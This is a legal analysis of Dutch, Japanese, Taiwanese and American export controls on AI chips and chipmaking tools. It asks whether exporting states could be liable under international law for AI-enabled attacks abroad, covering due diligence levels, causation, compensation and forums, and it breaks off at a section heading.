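Officials in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and the United States decide which chips and chipmaking tools may be exported. They mainly look for military uses, weapons of mass destruction and threats to their own country's security. As of December 2026, none of these governments has published a requirement that officials assess harm to other countries from AI accidents or misuse.

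That does not prove they take too little care. A court would judge what the officials did, whatever their motives, so a control that a government adopted to protect itself could still count in its favour if it also made an attack on V less likely.

### Dutch licences for ASML's machines

Since September 2023, Dutch firms have had to apply to the Central Import and Export Office for a national licence to export advanced chipmaking equipment. The requirement is meant to reduce risks to national and international security, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *Dutch national additional export control measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

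The government has since widened the requirement twice, both times for security reasons. The first change, in the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), covered more deep ultraviolet machines. As a result, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company applies to the Dutch government rather than the American one for licences to ship two of its older models. The second added a limited set of tools for other manufacturing steps. The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) explains that buyers could combine these tools with foreign technology to make chips for advanced military applications.

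Dutch officials decide applications case by case. The EU's regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, lists what officials must consider, including the intended end use, the risk of diversion, foreign and security policy, and the state's international obligations. Officials probably weigh the same matters under the national measure. If a court held that the duty to prevent covers exports, officials could apply that duty without a new statute because they must already consider international obligations.

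Dutch law might already let the government consider V's safety. In a 1995 case about Germany's refusal to license the export of an industrial oven to Libya, the European Court of Justice held that a serious disturbance to foreign relations or to the peaceful coexistence of nations can affect a member state's security. The Dutch government could use this reasoning to refuse an export license for a machine that seemed likely to contribute to attacks on V, but it would not have to.

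The Dutch government also considers the interests of its industry. In November 2026 it formally rejected the MATCH Act, an American bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government cited sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML.

### Japanese licences for Tokyo Electron's tools

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issues Japan's export licences. The equipment it added to the control list in July 2023 includes Tokyo Electron's coater-developers for EUV. METI's officials generally ask whether the goods will reach the declared user, whether that user will manage them properly, and whether anybody might use them in a way that threatens international peace and security.

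International peace and security is a wider purpose than Japan's own defence. An attack that paralysed hospitals throughout V might threaten it, especially if V blamed another government, so an official could perhaps consider that danger under the present statute. But the practice is narrower, since according to CSIS, Japan's list of restricted end users contains only organisations involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

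METI also does not review every sale separately. Exporters can use a general licence for 42 countries and regions, including Taiwan and South Korea, so a coater-developer bound for TSMC may leave Japan without any official reviewing the order.

CSIS describes two weaknesses in how Japan has enforced its controls. In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for three groups of chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, and Japanese firms legally moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands announced their controls on chipmaking equipment in March but did not enforce them until July and September respectively. Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile equipment, and China's imports of it in June and July rose to $5 billion, from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

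### Taiwanese licences for TSMC's chips

Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs controls exports under the Foreign Trade Act. Exporters need a permit for goods on its list of strategic high-tech commodities. Since 2004, Taiwan has also had a "catch-all" control to strengthen checks on end uses and end users, according to *Taiwan Export Control Information*, a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that licenses exports.

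The ministry's reasons resemble those in the Netherlands and Japan. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation* reports that the ministry restricts more than 10,800 companies, institutions and individuals, citing national security and the spread of weapons. Taiwan News describes a draft that would add 18 items, including advanced semiconductor tools and quantum computers, because they could have military uses.

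The main gap concerns AI chips themselves. In October 2026 the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taiwan would add AI servers and the most advanced semiconductors to its control list. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, until Taiwan does so, sending them to China without permission is not a crime in itself, and prosecutors must find another law that the smuggler broke. The maximum penalties under the Foreign Trade Act are five years in prison and a fine of about $95,000, according to *A tougher regulatory framework* by the Taiwanese lawyer Effie Peng.

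Kung attributed the change to commitments in Taiwan's new trade agreement with the United States. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) also reports that Taiwan plans to match the American foreign direct product rule. The ministry was still drafting the controls in early December, according to *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制* (商傳媒, 2026).

For now, Taiwan relies heavily on American licensing. In November the ministry explained that Taiwanese manufacturers mostly fill other companies' orders, and that the American customer applies to Washington for any licence an order needs (聯合新聞網, *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級*, 2026). This arrangement would not help V, because the manufacturer in T designs its own chips and has no American customer to apply for a licence.

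### American licences for AI chips

The United States has the most detailed system. Until January 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, presumed that it would deny licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it changed to case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, if they ship from the United States. The applicant has to certify, among other things, that:

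- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert foundry capacity from American users;
- the total computing power of that chip model sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the chips are not for military, intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use;
- the buyer screens its own customers, including those who rent the chips remotely, and keeps the chips physically secure;
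- an independent laboratory in the United States will check each shipment, usually by testing a sample.

The laboratory measures the chips' speed and memory, but nobody has to test what a model trained on the chips could do. The head of the agency said when announcing the rule that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

One condition would be useful to a country like V. A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to any user the applicant has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. An attacker would want to copy those weights. But the condition only limits who gets the model, and does not require the developer to find out whether the model can disable a hospital.

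The November 2026 rule covers chips used in data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre in any country will provide a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's peak speed. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold.

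Exporters must ask how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, American officials will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that a change of use after delivery can require a licence even if the chips' present owner had no part in the original sale.

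The same rule requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that officials will consider American national security and foreign policy, how effective the importing country's export controls are, and how well it cooperates on enforcement.

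The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) does mention AI misuse in its introduction, with examples such as better weapons of mass destruction, "targeted cyber-disruption" and disinformation. Disabling V's hospitals would count as cyber-disruption. But the agency is concerned with threats to American security and foreign policy, so an official would have reason to consider V's patients only if an attack on them also affected American interests.

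The American controls also depend mainly on where a buyer is and who owns it. Suppose B is in none of the listed country groups, and the firm in B has local owners and no Chinese customers. Its order for 100,000 chips would probably not need an American licence, no matter how poor the firm's security was.

### Three levels of care

No treaty or judgment specifies how much care a government must take over chip exports. One can infer three possible levels from the cases and the Prevention Articles, but these levels matter only if the duty to prevent covers such exports.

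At the lowest level, a government has a law that requires licences for the dangerous goods, punishes evasion and lets officials act on a specific warning. At the middle level, officials also assess the end use and the AI risk before a sale, make exporters check their customers, and consult any states at risk that they can identify. At the highest level, a licence also depends on the buyer's safety practices, such as testing models before release. The government refuses the sale if the danger remains too great, and monitors the buyer after delivery if the sale goes ahead.

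| System | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (tools) | Met | Officials consider end use, but have no published test for AI risk | Officials can refuse; no published conditions on AI safety |
| Japan (tools) | Met for listed tools | End-use checks, but often no separate review for trusted destinations | Officials can refuse; no published conditions on AI safety |
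| Taiwan (chips) | Partly met, since controls on AI chips are still in draft | Checks aimed at weapons and listed users | Little at present |
| United States (chips) | Met for certain destinations and users | Thorough customer checks; AI misuse matters as a threat to American interests | Refusals, security conditions and duties after delivery, but no safety testing |

The American system has some features of the highest level but does not meet the middle one. BIS can track a chip for years after the sale without ever asking whether the models trained on it endanger anyone outside the United States. It already has the staff, forms and legal powers to ask. Adding a question about AI risk would cost much less than building a licensing system from nothing, so the American government would find it hard to argue that the assessment was beyond its means.

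V could also cite the American rules as evidence that customer checks and monitoring are "reasonably available" to other governments. That works for customer checks, which any licensing office can require. It works less well for monitoring after delivery, because a data centre operator in B follows the American rules mainly for fear of losing its supply of American technology, and T may have no comparable threat. The American rules also do not show that states have a legal duty to take such measures.

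Current international law could fairly easily support the lowest level. A duty to prevent harm would mean little if a government had no power to stop dangerous exports or ignored a credible warning about one. The ICJ's statement in *Pulp Mills* that a state must enforce its rules with some vigilance also fits this level well.

The law could support much of the middle level too. Prior authorisation and risk assessment are central to the Prevention Articles, and Costa Rica broke the law by not assessing the environmental impact of its road before building it. The legal support for consultation is weaker, because its status as custom is less certain and T would rarely know whom to consult. A court could reasonably expect T to consult B, whose identity T knows, and to contact V once T had reason to think V might be affected.

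A court could not require the highest level for every sale, because T has no authority to inspect a data centre in B and governments have not agreed what safe AI development involves. But parts of that level could become obligatory in a particular case. If T has credible evidence that the firm in B plans an attack, T has to refuse a licence, even one with careful conditions.

### A chip sale and a tool sale

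T's sale of 100,000 chips to the firm in B is a good test of the middle level. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, the order is worth $3 billion. Officials in T could ask who owns the firm, who will rent its computing power, what kind of models it expects to train, how it will protect the weights, and whether B regulates the data centre. This might take a few officials several weeks, which T would struggle to call disproportionate for an order of this size.

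T could also license the chips in stages, say 20,000 at a time, and check whether the firm had kept its promises before licensing the next batch. T's influence would end with the last delivery, unless the firm expected to buy again.

N's sale of a lithography machine to the manufacturer in T is different, because the machine will print many kinds of chips for many customers. Assuming roughly 60 usable chips per wafer, 20 EUV exposures per wafer and 200 exposures an hour, B's order would take one EUV machine about a week, and the machine may run for decades. N's officials cannot assess what it will produce in a particular week ten years later.

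They can, however, check whether the manufacturer knows who its customers are and whether T licenses AI chips. American officials already consider the quality of a country's export controls when they license sales to Malaysia or Brazil, so such a check is practical. A Dutch or Japanese official who checked Taiwan in 2026 would have found that its controls on AI chips were still in draft. That would be a reason to ask Taipei when the controls would take effect, but not to stop sales to TSMC, which has its own compliance staff and also has to follow American rules.

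N can also keep some influence after the sale by requiring a licence for spare parts, software updates and visits from the toolmaker's engineers. If the manufacturer in T kept selling chips to buyers who had misused them before, N could threaten to refuse these licences. But without parts, the manufacturer's machines could also stop making chips for cars and medical equipment. Withdrawing service would therefore be proportionate only after a serious failure that T would not correct, and N should normally start with a warning or a condition on the next service licence.

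T therefore has to examine a particular buyer more closely before delivery, while N has a lighter duty that lasts longer. The ICJ accepted general procedures for diffuse risks, so Japan's general licence for trusted destinations may be enough for the tool sale if METI regularly reviews whether those destinations control their own chip exports.

### The TSMC chips that reached Huawei

American restrictions cut off Huawei's access to TSMC in 2020. In late 2024, investigators found TSMC-made chips inside Huawei's AI processor, the Ascend 910B. TSMC had made them for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped supplying Sophgo as soon as this came to light. The Dutch technology site Tweakers, summarising a Reuters report, says that the United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist and considered fining TSMC $1 billion or more. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

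The case shows that a careful government should do more as it learns more about a risk. Before the discovery, officials in Taipei and Washington knew that Huawei wanted advanced chips and could not order them openly. An analyst told Reuters that the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei had been too high. That was a reason to question large orders for AI chips from any little-known Chinese designer, but not evidence against Sophgo.

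The discovery alerted the governments to one intermediary, Sophgo, and to a method that others could copy. Stopping Sophgo's deliveries did not prevent others from using the method. That required new checks on other designers, and the United States introduced some within about three months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out procedures for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips. A foundry must now presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips that need a licence, unless it has good grounds to conclude otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in China or one of several other countries.

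Taiwan moved more slowly. It added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted entities in June 2025, but two years after the discovery it still had not made unauthorised exports of AI chips to China a crime. Taiwan could argue that TSMC had cut Sophgo off, that American licensing covered the most worrying sales, and that legislation takes time. These points are fair for the first few months but less convincing after two years, because the discovery had shown that TSMC's checks and the American rules could both fail.

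V could not simply present this as a breach of the no-harm rule, because although the chips reached a company that the American government distrusts, nobody has shown that Huawei used them to cause significant harm in a third country. But the case is useful as evidence of notice. If T had been through a similar episode before it licensed the order from B, its officials could not say they had never thought an intermediary might hide the real user.

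The American government has been slow in other cases. In September 2020 it warned the toolmaker Applied Materials by letter that certain shipments to SMIC needed a licence because of the risk of military use. The company then sent partly built equipment to South Korea, finished it there and shipped it on to SMIC, apparently believing that finishing it there took it outside American controls. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* counts 56 alleged violations up to July 2022, involving goods worth about $126 million. The settlement, for twice that amount, was not announced until February 2026.

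The US government also took more than two years to investigate whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. It blacklisted the company in November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia said it had stopped selling to Megaspeed, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Proving a violation may take that long, but a government needs less proof to pause deliveries. If T received a credible warning about the firm in B, due diligence would require T to hold the next shipment while it investigated.

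### The EU's due diligence law for companies

EU company law is unlikely to fill the gaps in European governments' export licensing. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 requires very large companies to look for and address harm to human rights and the environment in their operations and "chain of activities". For goods on their way to customers, the chain includes only distribution, transport and storage that business partners carry out for the company. It excludes even these activities if the product falls under EU dual-use export controls and a government has authorised the export.

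Amendments in 2026 limited the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and delayed its application until 2029. They do not appear to have changed the exclusion for licensed exports. ASML is well above the new size limits, so the exclusion matters for its machines, assuming a national licence counts as authorisation under the EU regulation.

The exclusion removes little that would have helped V, because the chain of activities does not include a customer's use of a product. Without the exclusion, ASML would have to consider how its partners store and transport a lithography machine, but not what TSMC prints with it.

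If N were an EU member, however, the directive would weaken one of its defences. N could not argue that its officials had assessed the sale lightly because the toolmaker's own legal duties would cover the rest, since the EU left the risks of customers' use to the licensing office. That division of responsibility doesn't create a duty under international law, but if such a duty exists, N would have to show that somebody in its government had looked at those risks.

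### Trade law

Refusing a sale can also break international trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) from restricting exports, including through licences. Governments usually defend chip controls under its security exception, Article XXI. In 2019 a WTO panel held, in a dispute over Russian limits on transit traffic, that a state has wide but not unlimited discretion to decide when this exception applies. China filed a complaint against the American chip controls in December 2022, but no panel has ruled on them.

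The exception fits V's case badly because it covers measures that a state considers necessary for "its essential security interests". T could use it to keep chips from a hostile army if the article's other conditions are met. But if T refused the sale only to protect patients in V, it would be protecting V's interests rather than its own. T could argue that fewer cyberattacks worldwide would make it safer too, but a panel might find that argument too broad, since almost any foreign danger could qualify.

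A different exception, Article XX(b), covers measures necessary to protect human life or health, and its text does not require those people to live in the state taking the measure. This exception gives T less discretion, because T would have to show that the refusal was necessary and did not discriminate arbitrarily between countries. If its officials had studied the firm in B and found that it would not protect its models, T could probably give good reasons for refusing. Justifying a ban on sales to every developing country would be much harder. Trade law therefore gives T another reason to assess buyers individually, as the middle level requires.

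### Importing countries' claims to development

B also has an interest in the sale, because its universities, hospitals and companies may need the data centre, and most of them have nothing to do with the attacker. Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, argues in *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that American chip controls create a legal hierarchy of countries. He mainly criticises the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted every country into three tiers. About 20 close allies could buy freely, countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and most of the developing world was in between.

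A country in the middle tier could have imported about 50,000 H100-class chips between 2025 and 2027 before facing further licence requirements. It could have doubled that number by agreeing to align its export controls with American standards. B's single order would have used all of the doubled allowance.

Kumar objects that the United States drew up these tiers without the consent of the countries it was sorting, and that those countries had no right to an explanation and nowhere to appeal. He thinks this undermines the sovereign equality of states under the UN Charter and the right to development, which the General Assembly declared in 1986. He accepts that exporters may have legitimate security interests, but at a minimum he wants publicly stated criteria, a role for affected countries in setting them, and some procedure for review.

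The United States never enforced the tiers, and it formally abolished them in November 2026. Kumar's complaint about procedure still applies to the rule that replaced them. The new licence requirements for Malaysia, Brazil and the others took effect the day they were published, and the public comment period began only then.

His argument is weaker as a claim of legal right. The 1986 declaration is not a treaty, and the United States voted against it. Sovereign equality does not entitle a country to buy another country's goods. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held that a state may stop trading with another when it wishes, unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it to continue. B could not force T to sell without such a treaty, though GATT might be one if both are WTO members.

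Development matters more as a factor in the balance of interests under Article 10 of the Prevention Articles. If B is the state of origin because the training happens there, its economic and social benefits count directly. If T is the state of origin because of its exports, Article 10 does not mention the benefits to B, which is only the customer. But the list of factors is open, and a court would have good reason to include B's benefits. Otherwise T and V could negotiate an arrangement that suited them both and left B with most of the burden.

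B's losses from a refusal would be immediate and fairly certain, while V's gain would depend on an attack that might never happen and on B not finding another supplier. This supports trying measures that would harm B less before refusing. T could ask the firm in B to secure its model weights, test its models for hacking ability and report serious incidents, and it could ask B's government to supervise the data centre. If they agreed, T would have less reason to refuse and B would still get its chips.

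Kumar's proposals would also help here. If T published its criteria, the firm in B would know what to improve, and a review procedure might correct a decision based on a false rumour about the firm's owners. T could still act on real evidence of danger. It could justify refusing a firm that would not name its customers, but would find it much harder to justify refusing to sell to anyone in B.

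## Breach, causation and remedies

Suppose a court accepts that T had to check the firm in B, and that T's officials approved the order without any check. The chips leave T in March, and the attack on V's hospitals comes in November. V will want to know when T broke the law and whether T has to pay for the damage.

### The careless licence and the later harm

A state breaches a procedural duty when it omits the required step. In *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had done this by building a road without first assessing its environmental impact. If T had a similar duty to assess the sale, it was in breach by the time the chips left in March, and V could bring a claim for that breach without waiting for an attack.

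The duty to prevent the harm itself may work differently. In the Bosnian genocide case (*Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, 2007), the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to act begins before any genocide occurs, but that the state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If the same is true of transboundary harm, T breached the duty to prevent only in November.

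The judges based this point on Article 14(3) of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), under which a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. They called this a general rule. But the articles also recognise duties that a state can breach by failing to take precautions, even if no harm follows. The content of each duty determines which kind it is.

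The ICJ has not clearly said which kind the no-harm rule contains. Nicaragua lost its substantive claim over the road because it could not prove significant harm, which suggests that harm has to occur. But in the 2025 climate opinion, the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the obligations* (2025), the judges say that a state commits a wrongful act if it fails to exercise due diligence, and that responsibility does not depend on whether the act causes harm. Climate damage was already under way, however, so they did not need to consider a careless state whose neighbours were unharmed. V could avoid this uncertainty by claiming that T breached its duty to assess in March and its duty to prevent in November.

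The date of the breach matters most if V discovers the carelessness before the attack. If the breach occurred in March, V could demand at once that T stop further deliveries. T might reply that a licence is only a preparatory step, like the works Czechoslovakia built to divert the Danube. The ICJ dated that breach from the actual diversion in October 1992, because Czechoslovakia could have abandoned the works until then. T's reply makes sense for a licence that it can still revoke, but not for chips that have already left the country.

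Some breaches also last longer than others. Canada's breach lasted as long as smoke from the Trail smelter kept causing damage. The International Law Commission gives the contrasting example of a duty to keep information from being published, which may serve no purpose after publication. Similarly, once somebody has put a model's files online, T cannot reverse the leak, though it can still stop supplying the firm that allowed it.

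### Why Serbia owed no compensation

A state has to compensate only for injury that its breach caused. The ICJ requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. Marques, a doctoral researcher in law and cybersecurity, describes the two parts of causation in a March 2026 article on AI in cyber operations. Factual causation means that the harm would not have happened but for the conduct. Legal causation means that the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding the state responsible.

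Serbia failed to prevent the Srebrenica genocide but did not have to pay compensation, because factual causation was not established. On 14 July 1995, after Bosnian Serb forces had taken the town, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, met President Slobodan Milošević in Belgrade and pressed him to get aid agencies access to the civilians and prisoners. The American general Wesley Clark later testified that Milošević told him he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to do this". Milošević denied saying so. The International Court of Justice concluded that the authorities in Belgrade must have known of a serious risk of genocide.

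Serbia's inaction was therefore a breach. But the International Court of Justice would award compensation only if it could conclude, with a sufficient degree of certainty, that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty. Nobody had shown that Serbia's influence would have stopped Mladić, so Bosnia received only a declaration that Serbia had broken the law.

The reasoning is consistent, but it has the uncomfortable result that a government that might have saved thousands of people owes no compensation if it might also have failed. Bosnia had based its compensation claim partly on the accusation that Serbia itself committed the genocide, so the lesser wrong of failing to prevent it got less attention than it deserved. The judges could still have considered compensating survivors for the distress of knowing that Serbia had not even tried.

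Albania, by contrast, had to pay Britain full compensation for failing to warn of the mines. The outcomes differed because a warning would have led the captains to stop their ships, whereas Serbia would have had to dissuade a general intent on murder.

V's best claim for compensation may therefore be that T failed to warn it, if T's intelligence service knew of the attack in advance. With a warning, V could have disconnected its hospitals' computers or called in experts, and it would have had good reason to do so. Refusing an export licence, by contrast, prevents the attack only if the developer and the attacker cannot find another way.

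The ICJ has since ordered a state to pay compensation for failing to restrain others. Uganda occupied the Congolese district of Ituri around 2000 and did not stop armed groups from killing and looting there. In 2022 the court required Uganda to prove that a particular injury in Ituri did not result from its failure as occupier. It awarded the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million, which also covered other injuries. V could not count on the same shift in the burden of proof, because Uganda had authority over Ituri and T has none over B.

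### Harm with many contributors

In the climate proceedings, the ICJ held that the usual causation test is flexible enough for climate change, and that the required link may vary with the rule the state broke and the nature of the injury. It rejected some governments' argument that nobody could prove causation when greenhouse gases come from everywhere, and others' argument that the judges should presume it. The causal link is "more tenuous" than with local pollution, but a claimant may still be able to prove it on the facts.

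Under the climate opinion, a court first asks whether climate change caused an event, such as a flood or a heatwave, and then how far a particular state is responsible for the damage. Scientists can often answer the first question, and can also estimate each state's total emissions, past and present.

V would first have to prove that the attacker used a model trained in B. Investigators might be able to prove this if they seized the attacker's computer or obtained records from the data centre. V would then have to show how T's carelessness contributed to the damage. The climate comparison is less useful here. Emissions add up, so a state's share of them gives some indication of its share of the warming. But if T supplied 60% of the chips in the data centre, T did not necessarily cause 60% of the damage, because the developer might have trained the same model on the other 40% in a few more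 months.

The flexibility also has limits, because the judges did not apply the test to any government and used the same formula under which Bosnia's claim had failed. The formula may matter less than how much proof a court demands. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, Oyarzábal (2026) tells the ILC that other tribunals use terms such as "sufficient causal link", "foreseeability" or "proximate cause". He cites the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which concluded that the choice of words often does not affect the outcome. He would like the ILC to explain when each factor applies and what standard of proof it requires.

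If B and T both broke the law, they might also argue over who pays. Suppose the attack cost V $2 billion. Under the ILC's commentary, V could claim the whole sum from T, as Britain did from Albania, unless T could show that a separate part of the damage was unrelated to its breach. But in the Uganda case the ICJ said that judges should sometimes divide responsibility among the states that contributed, and the climate opinion repeats this. Neither text explains how to calculate the shares. T would argue for a small share, since B could have closed the data centre.

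### Free choices in the importing state

T and N could also argue under the second part of the test that other people's decisions broke the chain of causation. The developer chose what to train, B's government chose how closely to supervise it, and the attacker chose to disable hospitals.

This defence is weak if T had to check buyers because some of them might misuse the chips. Iran could not escape responsibility for the hostages by pointing out that militants had seized them. The International Law Commission thinks the case for full reparation is even stronger when the other cause is a private person rather than another state. It also asks whether the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

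Marques reaches a similar conclusion about states that use AI in their own cyber operations. Security experts know well that people can corrupt a model's training data or trick it with misleading inputs, so a state that ignores these methods cannot call the result unforeseeable. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented interference might break the chain of causation. The same distinction between familiar and unprecedented misuse applies to a government that exports chips, although it is further from the harm than one that launches the software.

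So the details of the theft or misuse would matter. Another theft would be foreseeable if the firm in B had already lost one model to hackers, but T would have a much better defence if a foreign intelligence service broke in by a new method. B's conduct would matter in the same way. T could foresee harm if B had no rules for data centres, but perhaps not if B had promised to inspect this one every month and secretly stopped.

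N's position is stronger than T's, because N may have licensed the machine years before this order. Even if N's officials were careless, V would struggle to show that this attack was a foreseeable result.

The test also excludes some losses. In the *Alabama* case, the arbitrators refused to consider American claims for higher insurance premiums and the cost of a longer war because these were too indirect. V could claim for deaths, medical costs and ruined equipment, but probably not for a later fall in foreign investment. A court could also reduce the award if V's health ministry had ignored an urgent security update for a year or taken weeks to use working backups.

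### If the buyer could get chips elsewhere

T's most obvious argument is that refusing the sale would have been pointless because the firm in B would have bought its chips from somebody else. The Bosnian judgment largely defeats this argument on breach, since a state cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed. But the judges required only measures that "might have contributed" to prevention. If an identical chip were readily available elsewhere at the same price, T could fairly say that a refusal would contribute nothing, though it would still have to explain why it had not assessed the sale.

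The real market in 2026 is far from that. China has the most developed alternative to the restricted supply chain, but SMIC is far smaller than TSMC, and Chinese companies still want American chips.

Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, nearly all for China. B's order would have taken half of them. Huawei has probably expanded since then, but a foreign buyer would still compete with Chinese companies for its output.

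Switching to another designer would not help the buyer either, since most of Nvidia's competitors also use TSMC. If T's manufacturer is as dominant as TSMC, a firm that T refuses will find it hard to buy 100,000 comparable new chips. The firm might instead rent computing power abroad, buy used or smuggled chips, or train a smaller model. These options take time and money, but they may be good enough for an attacker.

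N has the strongest argument about remoteness but the weakest one about substitution, except for tools such as etchers that competitors also make.

Even if nobody could have trained B's model without T's chips, the attacker might have been able to disable the hospitals with another model. V would have to show that no other model was good enough, or at least that the attacker could not have obtained such a model in time.

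### From 2% to 1.5%

Suppose, using invented figures, that selling the chips leads to a 2% chance of a disaster in V, and that refusing the sale would lower the chance only to 1.5%, because the firm might obtain chips elsewhere. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, refusing the sale reduces the expected loss from $20 billion to $15 billion. This $5 billion reduction is more than the $3 billion price assumed for the whole order.

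A court could well conclude that T should have refused, or at least attached conditions that lowered the risk as much as a refusal would have. T would not have to eliminate the danger. A duty to reduce risk can require a measure that usually makes no difference, just as a hospital must wash its instruments even though most patients would not catch anything from unwashed ones.

Now suppose that T sells the chips and the disaster happens. In 1,000 identical situations, there would be 20 disasters after a sale and 15 after a refusal. If refusing never causes a disaster that selling would have avoided, it prevents five of the 20. The chance that it would have prevented this particular disaster is therefore

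$$\frac{2\% - 1.5\%}{2\%} = 25\%.$$

V has to convince the court that a refusal would have averted the disaster, but the probability that it would have is only 25%. T may therefore have broken the law and still owe no compensation. A refusal would have to reduce the chance of disaster to below 1% for causation to be more likely than not, and to 0.1% for causation to be 95% likely.

The 25% is a minimum if refusals can also backfire, for example because the firm might turn to a supplier that asks no questions about security. If refusing prevents eight of the 20 disasters but causes three others, the total still falls by five, and the chance that refusing would have prevented this disaster rises to 40%, which is still less than half.

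Evidence about the actual attack could change the odds much more. If the attacker used the model two weeks after its training ended, and the firm would have needed a year to find other chips, a refusal would almost certainly have prevented an attack that November. T could still argue that a refusal would only have postponed the attack. V could answer that it was about to replace its hospitals' old software, so a later attack might have done less harm.

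V might also ask for a quarter of its losses, to reflect the lost chance of avoiding them. Courts in some countries, including France, award compensation for a lost chance in certain cases, but the ICJ did not do so for Bosnia. The climate opinion allows a lump sum in exceptional cases when the exact extent of the damage is uncertain. That would not help V, which can show how large its losses were but not who caused them.

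### Who can complain, and where

V can complain because it is the injured state. Other states could complain only if T owes the duty to the international community as a whole, an obligation lawyers call *erga omnes*. In the climate opinion, the ICJ put the duty to prevent transboundary harm in this category where it protects the climate and other parts of the environment from greenhouse gases. It reasoned that all states have an interest in shared resources such as the atmosphere. That reasoning does not cover hospitals in V, which are not a shared resource, but it would come closer to covering an engineered virus that could spread everywhere.

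A state that has suffered no injury could ask T to stop its wrongful conduct, promise not to repeat it, and make reparation to V, but could claim nothing for itself. Oyarzábal notes that it remains open whether such a state can seek compensation on behalf of an injured one. The question could matter if V depends on T for chips and is afraid to sue.

V would struggle to find a court that could hear its claim. The Netherlands and Japan have accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, with exceptions, so V could sue either there if it had done the same. To sue Japan, V would need to have accepted the jurisdiction at least a year before filing. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and Taiwan has no access to the ICJ.

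The ICJ could rule against T even without B as a party to the case. The court will not decide a case if it must first rule on the responsibility of a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. But V's complaint would be about T's own carelessness, which the court could judge without deciding whether B broke the law, much as it held Albania responsible without deciding who had laid the mines. If V instead accused T of helping B to commit a wrong, the court might be unable to hear the claim, because it would first have to decide whether B had committed one.

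If V could not sue, it could ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on chip exports. The climate opinion took 28 months from the request. V would get neither a finding against T nor compensation.

V might also want somebody to establish the facts. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) would let any party to a dispute require an impartial fact-finding commission if negotiations over how to settle it fail. But the articles are not a treaty, so T could decline.

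Domestic courts offer another route. V's own courts would normally have to respect T's immunity for governmental acts such as licensing, but courts in the exporting state would not. In October 2025, after three non-profit organisations sued, the Dutch Supreme Court told the government to reassess a licence for sending F-35 fighter parts to Israel, but left the new decision to the minister. The case shows that a court can review an export licence because of harm to people abroad. However, it depended on specific rules for arms exports, including the Arms Trade Treaty, so it does not show that a Dutch court would apply the no-harm rule to lithography machines.

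### What a court could order

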